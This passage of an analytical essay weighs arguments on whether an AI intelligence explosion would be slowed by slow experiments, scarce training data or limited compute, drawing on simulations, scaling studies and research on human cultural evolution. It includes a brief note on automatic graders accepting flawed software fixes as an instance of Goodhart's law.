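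| The same, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden explosion, because a large speed-up needs a hard search, and in physical fields a hard search comes with slow tests. Adding dead ends to the easy scenario raised the superintelligence's speed-up over the regular researcher from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the regular researcher wasted more time. The superintelligence finished no sooner than before. Approval delays reduced its advantage most in digital fields, because an agent that wastes almost no time on dead ends spends most of its time waiting.

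The long times in physical fields follow directly from the inputs. An agent had to confirm about nine hypotheses, each test took 100 units, and an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units. Whether that is slow depends on how long a unit is. If a physical test takes a month, the regular researcher needs a little over seven years and the superintelligence about ten months. This rules out an explosion within days, the version Luuk set out to refute, wherever progress depends on such tests. But the superintelligence would still finish well within Yudkowsky's two years.

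### Where the cap of nine comes from

The cap follows largely from the model's assumptions. Skill in this model is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and M cannot exceed 1/b2 however capable the other agent is. Luuk set b2 at 0.1, which caps M at 10, but did not base that value on measurements of scientists. When he set b2 at 0.009, the same superintelligence finished the physical scenario 55 times sooner than its rival.

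The scale also stops at 1, the score of a perfect chooser, so an agent that was better in some other way would score no higher. Luuk reports that a perfect chooser beat the superintelligence by only 2% to 12%, and concludes that more intelligence would add little. But raising skill from 0.9 to 1 is an increase of only about 11%, so the gain could hardly have been larger.

One part of the cap would survive any change of scale. If a fifth of a scientist's experiments succeed, nobody can have more than five times as many successes per experiment. But successes per experiment are only one factor in the speed of research:

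gain per month = tests per month × share of tests that succeed × gain from each success

In Luuk's model, skill mainly affects the middle factor. A better scientist might also design one experiment that settles several questions, as agricultural researchers do when they vary seed, fertiliser and watering in a single trial. Luuk's agents get only one yes or no from each test. He argues that richer experiments would add little because the perfect chooser already needs close to the fewest possible tests, but that minimum holds only if agents confirm one thing at a time.

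Luuk calls the fixed length of tests his strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent faster tests, and he replies that validating the new method would also take time. That is true, but the method only needs to be validated once. If a project needs 100 month-long tests in a row, and the researchers first spend ten months on an instrument that cuts each test to three days, they finish in about 20 months instead of 100. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this possibility out.

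Research can still be slow when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because the experiments can't be run side by side, and some are hard to shorten. Without a reliable early sign of harm, for example, nobody can learn in a month whether a drug is safe to take for ten years. A simulation with chosen inputs can't show how many of the steps toward a powerful technology are like this, because that is an empirical question.

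Luuk makes an exception for purely digital fields, where trial and error can run quickly and in parallel. Most AI research fits this exception, because its experiments are software runs whose duration depends largely on compute. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a software intelligence explosion to be slow, and applies more to what the resulting systems could do in medicine or manufacturing.

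### Practice on real problems

An AI that was superb at AI research might know very little about anything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks it would stay that way as long as its developers kept it in a data centre. Getting good at most things takes practice, which requires a supply of real problems.

Reed argues that language models learned to program well because the internet contains the programs themselves. For most other work, it contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps people took. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency would not solve the problem, because even a model that needed a thousandth as much data as today's models could not learn from data that does not exist.

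A system that learns through simulated practice has to grade its own attempts at tasks it does not yet understand, and any gap between the grade and the real goal will grow as the system gets better at earning the grade. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

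The other difficulty is economic. What customers will pay for, or how rivals will respond, depends on the preferences and knowledge of a great many people. Much of this information doesn't exist in usable form until those people act, so no simulator could contain it. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless about five minutes after the other players start to move.

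The remedy might be slow, according to Transformer. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such problems could add several years. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) for AI companies. He says the work depends heavily on scarce experts, such as people who are very good at attacking AI systems. AI companies' spending on outside data has nevertheless grown to billions of dollars a year.

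Reed has a good argument that an AI cannot master most work without leaving the data centre, but a weaker one that it would need years once it left. He admits that part of his case is a guess. His strongest point is that no learner can extract anything from zero data, but this no longer applies once the learner starts gathering data from the world. From then on, sample efficiency matters a great deal. Reed loses at the board game Twilight Imperium because he rarely plays it, whereas a hundred copies of an AI could play a hundred games in twelve hours if they found enough opponents.

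### Whether a way of learning transfers

Tom Davidson makes the fullest reply in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He expects AI systems to take over AI research first, then improve their own software very quickly inside a data centre, and only afterwards learn the thousands of other jobs in the economy. By then, they would no longer use today's wasteful training methods.

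People who doubt this often point out that neural networks generalise badly. Davidson agrees, but says they have confused a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games because nothing in it was specific to either. A learning algorithm finds patterns and can start again on a different subject. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and the control of robots. Similarly, people now study string theory using an ability to learn that evolved for life on the savanna.

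Davidson's argument requires that a method that needs little data in one field also needs little in others. Of his examples, only human learning shows this. AlphaZero and the transformer show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero moved between games with exact rules and clear outcomes, and it couldn't be applied directly to a company's accounts. The transformer carried over to images, but people still had to collect a very large number of them.

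Reed also responds to the human example, arguing that evolution tested its learners on a wide range of real problems, while researchers in a data centre would have no such range for comparing learning algorithms. Davidson thinks that AI companies are better placed than evolution was, because they can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, try it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and antiquated government computer systems, and revise it until it worked on all of them. They could also check it on a few real-world tasks. A method that transferred between such different tasks would be unlikely to fail completely outside the computer, though it might well do worse there.

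Davidson thinks the remaining data would then be quick to gather. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. Reed draws the opposite conclusion from his similar TSMC example, mainly because the two men imagine different learners. Reed's developers struggle to get anything out of messy recordings, which fairly describes current methods. Davidson assumes an AI that learns from them about as well as an apprentice would. Even that AI, like Patel's month-old copies, would not have seen how a decision turned out a year later.

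Companies might also refuse to hand over the data, because their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Davidson takes this more seriously than the technical problem. He thinks AI developers could pay very high prices for the data, or train a separate model for each company, which its competitors could not use. Separate models would slow learning, because lessons from one company's data would not be passed on to the other models. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software explosion.

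### Shortages during the explosion itself

All of this assumes that the explosion in the data centre happens, but a shortage of data might prevent it. Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means a company needs more data of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means its data cover the right skills but show them done too poorly. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing altogether, for example if the company has plenty of finished financial models but no record of how anyone builds one.

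He accepts that all three could delay the start. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce what companies gain from larger training runs, and little data exists on research skills such as knowing which experiment is worth doing. If practice on one research task does not help much with others, developers may have to create data for most parts of the job before AI can take it over.

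Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much once AI has taken over AI research. Forecasts of a software explosion extend a past trend in which developers reached the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. He grants that some improvements help only in larger training runs and that this could prevent a software explosion, but he counts this as a shortage of compute.

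Data quality is more of a problem. So far developers have brought their data closer to the best that people can do by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Davidson calls the limit of this approach the human-quality ceiling. Above it there is nobody to copy, so AI systems have to construct better examples than any they have seen, which takes a lot of computation. He thinks they can, because they can spend longer on each example and because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

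Progress should still slow down at the ceiling. Reed and Davidson both think that much of the measured improvement in training efficiency may have come from better data, so extending the trend probably overestimates how fast progress will be. But data in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, which Davidson finds plausible but does not show, the effect is probably small.

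The most original part of his argument is that little will have been written about new methods. He expects AI systems to match human researchers while they are still much worse at learning from few examples. They will make up for this with the enormous amount that people have written about current methods. Today's models learned about the transformer mostly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answered questions and pieces of code, and very little from the original paper. When an AI invents a successor to the transformer, none of this material will exist for it, so the AI could fall behind people on its own new methods even if it matches them on existing ones.

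Davidson calls this problem the paradigm tax. An AI could write up its discovery, but a handful of papers would not replace the millions of examples. It would have to generate many varied examples itself, and current models often learn less from artificial text than from human text. Companies could avoid the tax by staying with familiar methods, but would give up some of the best new ones. The tax ends once AI systems learn roughly as efficiently as people. Reed is more pessimistic, and told Transformer that new paradigms are probably just what an automated researcher would be bad at.

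### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson concludes that these shortages would delay an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. He reasons that losing human data would make each step from one generation of AI to the next harder by a similar proportion.

Suppose that without any handicap the first step takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, however many steps there are. If a handicap makes every step take 50% longer, the steps last 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the total approaches 36 months, but each step is still half as long as the one before. In practice something else would stop the process long before the steps became infinitely short, but up to that point Davidson is right about a constant handicap.

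The result changes if the handicap grows. In the third row of the table below, it starts at the same size and is multiplied by 1.5 at each step, while in the fourth row it doubles. In the last row, the handicap is instead a three-month wait that every step must include.

| Handicap | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
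| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1.5 times at first, growing by half each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 |
| 1.5 times at first, doubling each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |
| Three extra months at every step | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | no limit |

Suppose that without the handicap, each step would take a fraction q of the time the previous one took, and that the handicap is multiplied by g at each step. The steps then get shorter only if g × q is less than 1. If q is one half, the handicap must double at each step to stop the acceleration. But if each step would otherwise be only a tenth shorter than the last, 12% growth in the handicap per step is enough to stop it.

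There are reasons to think it would grow. The first methods that AI systems invent will probably resemble the transformer, so a lot of what people have written will still be of some use. After several more rounds, it may be almost useless. Human experts can check work slightly above their own level, but this will get harder as the gap widens. If Reed is right about systems that grade themselves, grading errors could also build up from one generation to the next.

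The handicap could shrink instead. An AI researcher would be working on sample efficiency, among other things, and each gain in it would reduce the paradigm tax. Davidson expects this, but he doesn't measure how the tax changes from one new method to the next, and nobody can until AI systems have invented several. His evidence that the human-quality ceiling has had little effect so far concerns the size of the first handicap, not its growth.

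The three-month wait is perhaps the more awkward case, because even a constant delay can end the acceleration. The steps get shorter for a while, then level off at a little over three months. Luuk's physical experiments would have this effect if each generation of AI depended on one. The three months of training that each new model needs today would have it too, unless developers could keep shortening the runs without losing what the longer ones achieve.

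## The case that compute sets the pace, and what past progress shows

### Sutton's bitter lesson

If computing power can produce whatever knowledge an AI system lacks, then a shortage of data is a shortage of compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made the historical case for this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation had ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge.

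In chess, one of his examples, researchers spent years trying to program a human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching a huge number of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more calculation beat programs built on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The expert knowledge usually helped at first, and researchers enjoyed putting it in, but it got in the way as computers became cheaper. Cyc, with its hand-entered common sense, fits the pattern, as does AlphaGo Zero, which overtook a program that had started from human games.

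Sutton's argument is about where knowledge should come from. He recommended search and learning, and learning requires data. In Go, programs can use compute to generate games to learn from, but the speech recognisers learned from recordings of people talking. This history is therefore much stronger evidence that compute beats hand-written knowledge than that compute can replace data. Computation also kept getting cheaper throughout the period Sutton described, so his examples give little idea of what researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

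Compute can produce some knowledge. A language model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. If a program can check the answers, the successful attempt becomes a training example that nobody had to write. This is one form of synthetic data, training data that AI systems generate. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about five million attempts for the same chance.

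The compute needed to learn something new therefore depends on how much the model already knows. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge similarly suggests that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to earn some reward.

### How much of the progress compute explains

Past progress offers a partial test of whether compute sets the pace. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The paper used a regression to estimate how a model's score depended on its training compute, its release period and the company that made it, and attributed the remaining variation to the individual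 model.

Scores cannot go above 100%, so they converted each one to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, ten times the compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Coming out in the last period instead of the first adds 0.69, for the same company and the same compute. That is worth as much as multiplying compute by

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

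This 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is their estimate of the algorithmic progress that all developers shared over roughly two years.

The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The improvement was 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, compute accounts for +2.9, shared progress for +0.7 and the change of company for +0.3. The remaining −1.3 is specific to the two models, because GPT-4.5 made poorer use of its compute by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 did by Meta's. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

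Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. A company with few chips could therefore match an old frontier model, but had little chance of building the best new one.

The figure of 80 to 90% largely reflects how much more compute grew than efficiency. The regression gives a doubling of either one the same weight, but compute grew 5,000-fold and efficiency only 7.5-fold. That is 3.7 tenfold increases for compute and about 0.9 for efficiency, so compute accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

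For the same reason, the result cannot show that compute was the binding constraint. The regression multiplies compute by efficiency, so it assumes that one percent more of either always has the same effect. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, the case without a ceiling. If better algorithms were useless without more chips, a regression of this form would not show it.

The data also have limits. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure is an outside estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that depend on such estimates, and compute was still the main source of frontier progress. They had also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while reasoning. With those models added, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

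### What comes with more compute

Companies that use more compute usually also use more data, and the regression cannot separate the two. Mertens and colleagues estimated training compute as

compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is there because training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. To use more compute, a developer must enlarge the network, train it on more text, or do both. The most efficient choice is to increase them about equally, so ten times the compute usually brings about three times the weights and three times the text. Part of the benefit that the regression credits to compute therefore comes from having more to learn from.

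A formula that Gundlach and colleagues use in an appendix gives an idea of how large that part might be. It comes from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, after the model its researchers trained, and it predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The last term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The table applies the formula to a network with 10 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens of text.

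| Change | Weights | Tokens | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 2.13 |
| Larger network and more text | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 100 | 1.91 |
| Larger network, same text | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.01 |
| Network of unlimited size, same text | no limit | 200 billion | no limit | 1.97 |

With the text held fixed, no amount of compute reduces the loss below 1.97. A developer who can also collect more text reaches that loss with about 20 times the original compute. The formula assumes that the model reads every token only once. Reading the same text again helps somewhat, and good synthetic text may help more, so the real limit is probably less strict. But the calculation suggests that compute set the pace in the past partly because developers could always collect more text.

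Apparent efficiency gains can also come partly from extra compute. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and that Microsoft and Nvidia each got about 60 times as much. These "company effects" include everything a company does differently. The paper's examples include high-quality datasets and teacher models, which are larger models used to train smaller ones by distillation.

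Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger network and then training it to imitate the original. The 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% ends with Minitron, whose compute figure leaves out what Nvidia used to train the larger network. Some of the apparent efficiency therefore comes from compute used earlier on larger models, and some from knowledge in the form of better data.

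### Improvements that need scale

Separating algorithms from compute is even harder if the best algorithms only work well with a lot of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance: 8, 6 and 7½ months. The estimates are close, but all three describe progress as a single rate that applies to everyone.

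Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind one such estimate, which put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They took a small transformer and changed one part at a time, such as how it tracks word order or the procedure that adjusts its weights. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

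Applied together, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after the researchers added estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold, leaving a gap of at least 290-fold.

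They then trained both designs at a range of sizes to see whether scale could explain the gap. As compute C grew, the part of the loss that a model can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. An improvement that requires ten times as much compute for the transformer therefore requires about 24 times as much for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

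Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The better balance came from the Chinchilla study, which showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. Like the transformer, this better balance helps more at larger scales. Together the two improvements account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Better data might explain some of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets.

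The 3,360-fold estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and final runs of three days on eight chips. If the gap between the two exponents changes by a quarter in either direction, with the curves fixed at the lower end of the tested range, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the conclusion that scale matters is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold figure.

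Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue after discoveries stop. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same methods, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but remains a constant twofold advantage when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would be crediting new ideas with gains that came from added compute.

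The results of Mertens and colleagues contain a hint of the same effect. They also ran their regression on smaller groups of models, and the coefficients they report are enough to calculate the shared efficiency gain in each group.

| Models in the regression | Log-odds added by ten times the compute | Shared efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
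| The 61 of those with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| The 61 of those with more compute | 0.47 | 51-fold |

Algorithmic progress looks about 30 times larger among the big models than among the small ones, which is what we would expect if better methods help most at large scale. Groups of 61 models are too small for precise estimates, and the figure of 51 could easily be wrong by a large factor. But the last row weakens the finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. If ten times the compute adds only 0.47 points of log-odds for large models, GPT-4.5's extra compute accounts for 1.7 points instead of 2.9.

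### If compute stopped growing

A software intelligence explosion would need better algorithms to make up for missing chips. Researchers usually assume that they always can, by modelling capability as algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could invent much better algorithms and see almost no benefit until somebody built more data centres.

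Under this formula, algorithms would have seemed to improve steadily as long as compute was growing. A long record of algorithmic progress therefore does not show that progress would continue on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent improvements may look unimpressive in small trials, so researchers short of compute could also fail to recognise them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible reason past improvements favoured large scale. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it and had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs. If chips became scarce for a long time, or if an AI had to improve itself on fixed hardware, research might turn to those methods, as some academic research already does. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical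 change.

Both explanations fit the record, because the leading companies have never spent years improving their algorithms without also adding chips. The toy formula is therefore a reason for caution about extending past trends, but only weak evidence that a software explosion would stall.

### Better data as a form of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for compute. This remainder includes gains from better training data, which Millidge argues make up most of it. He says that developers mainly scaled up their models and data from 2022 to 2024, and that algorithms started to contribute more in 2025, with new network designs and a new procedure for adjusting weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most progress in software may have come from data quality.

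Patel and Han made the latest direct measurement in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of web text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

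Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and texts, and compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, 10^19 calculations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

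The gains overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Changing both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold improvement from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7.

It is unclear whether data matter this much for the largest models. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is about 400 million times the largest budget in this experiment. A small network can store only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can learn from mediocre text without much harm. Many changes to model recipes were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. The choice of text also affects the results. The 2020 collection did worse than the 2019 one, probably because it included many patents, legal opinions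 and scientific papers that were of little use on these tests.

Patel and Han have nevertheless measured how much methods and data improve when the compute budget is fixed, which is the figure that forecasts of a software explosion depend on. They found that efficiency grows 57% a year, so it doubles about every 18 months, compared with 6 to 8 months in the usual estimates. Most of that improvement came from data. But the people who wrote these training recipes mostly wanted to build large models, so researchers who had to work with a fixed number of chips might improve efficiency faster.

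If data caused most of the improvement, then knowledge contributed more to past progress than the usual division between compute and algorithms suggests. Future progress is harder to judge. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gains from choosing better pages from the same archive are limited. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts, the obvious ways past that limit. They suggest comparing a model trained on synthetic data made from a small, excellent collection with one that reads the same collection several times. The result would help show how far compute can replace data.

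### The faster fall in loss in 2026

Progress in pretraining has recently sped up a great deal, at least at one company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted code from the company's own software that was kept out of the training data. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

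GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token probabilities of about 37% and 40%, respectively. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so the loss curve is a poor guide to what the next model can do.

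METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated how quickly the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This is more surprising than it may sound, because steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. In the usual scaling laws, the removable part of the loss is proportional to a small negative power of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It follows that

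speed at which loss falls = α × (loss − floor) × g

where α is a constant, the floor is the loss that no model can remove, and g is the growth rate of effective compute. The middle term shrinks as models improve. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, g must therefore have risen more than sevenfold, if the scaling law still holds. But g combines growth in compute with growth in efficiency, and both have the same effect on the loss. The curve cannot show which of them sped up.

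OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has already helped design its most recent models. A user of the forum LessWrong offers a more detailed explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

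If that is right, some of the sevenfold increase is catching up, and the rate since February would be a bad guide to the years ahead. It also suggests that neither compute nor known methods were the limit before 2026, since OpenAI had both but could not yet make them work together in a large training run. However, the explanation rests partly on outsiders' guesses about which model is which, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

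The measurement could also account for some of the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons across that change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because the body of test code is small.

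He also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. AI systems improved greatly in that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year. Pretraining can account for only a little of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mowshowitz credits most of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before they answer.

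Pretraining compute therefore did not set the pace at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025. Other kinds of compute may have, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it. But reinforcement learning also needs practice problems and reliable ways to grade the answers, so knowledge may have been just as scarce. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so it cannot help decide between compute and knowledge there. For pretraining, the question would be much easier to answer if OpenAI published the training compute of the same 13 models.

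## Whether human culture is a guide

AI companies have never spent years improving their software on a fixed stock of chips, but human history contains something like that experiment. The human brain has changed little over the last ten thousand years, while what people can do has grown enormously. If accumulated knowledge explains this, knowledge can produce very large gains on unchanged hardware. But the number of brains also grew from a few million to about eight billion, so some of the gains may come from having more hardware. People who hope shared learning will cause an explosion in AI capability and people who doubt it both cite this history.

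### Learning from one another

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans have settled almost every environment on Earth because of shared knowledge rather than innate intelligence. People alone in the wild often fail to find food, build shelter or avoid predators. Henrich attributes the success of groups to their "collective brains". People copy those around them, especially successful people, and sometimes improve on what they copied. Over many generations this process, which researchers call cumulative cultural evolution, produces tools and practices that no individual could have invented.

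Cultural learning can work even when nobody understands the result. A community may follow a long recipe that removes a poison from its food without knowing the poison is there. Brains still matter in this account, because useful know-how favoured people who were better at absorbing it, and those people then accumulated more of it. Harvard Magazine (2023) describes one result, a long childhood in which the brain stays easy to rewire while it takes in what the group knows.

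### Children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same 16 tasks. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task, whereas if people are specialists in learning from others, children too young for school should have led mainly on the social ones.

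| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, as Henrich's account would predict, though each participant had only three trials on that task and the demonstrators were human. The children also did better on several tasks about hidden physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be a general understanding of unseen causes, including other people's minds, which would be closer to general intelligence.

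The subjects' ages limit what the comparison can show. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would easily beat them on most of the physical tasks too. Culture and continued brain growth may both contribute to that later lead, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is good evidence that children are unusually skilled at social learning from an early age, but it does not show that adults without culture would reason like apes.

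### Whether more people means more know-how

If culture is a collective brain, a larger group should accumulate more. A model that Henrich published in 2004 gives a reason. Learners try to copy the most skilled person, and most of them fall short. But their results vary, and in a large group somebody will probably do better than the person they copied. The next generation can then copy that person. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, give the change in average skill per generation as

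change in skill = p × [−α + β(ε + ln N)]

where N is the number of people who share what they know, α is the skill that a typical learner loses in copying, β measures how much the results vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. The share of learning that comes from the best performer is p, and the rest comes from parents.

When β is 1 and α is 7, skill rises only if the group has more than about 620 members. A harder craft, with α at 9, needs more than about 4,500 members. A group that shrinks below the threshold gradually loses the skill. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago.

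In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested the idea by comparing fishing tools from ten island groups around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16, because the trap had 16 working parts. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 small-scale societies, where population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts.

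In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and most of the evidence. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect in simulations where everyone learns this way. They also dispute the Tasmanian example. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end sharp. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

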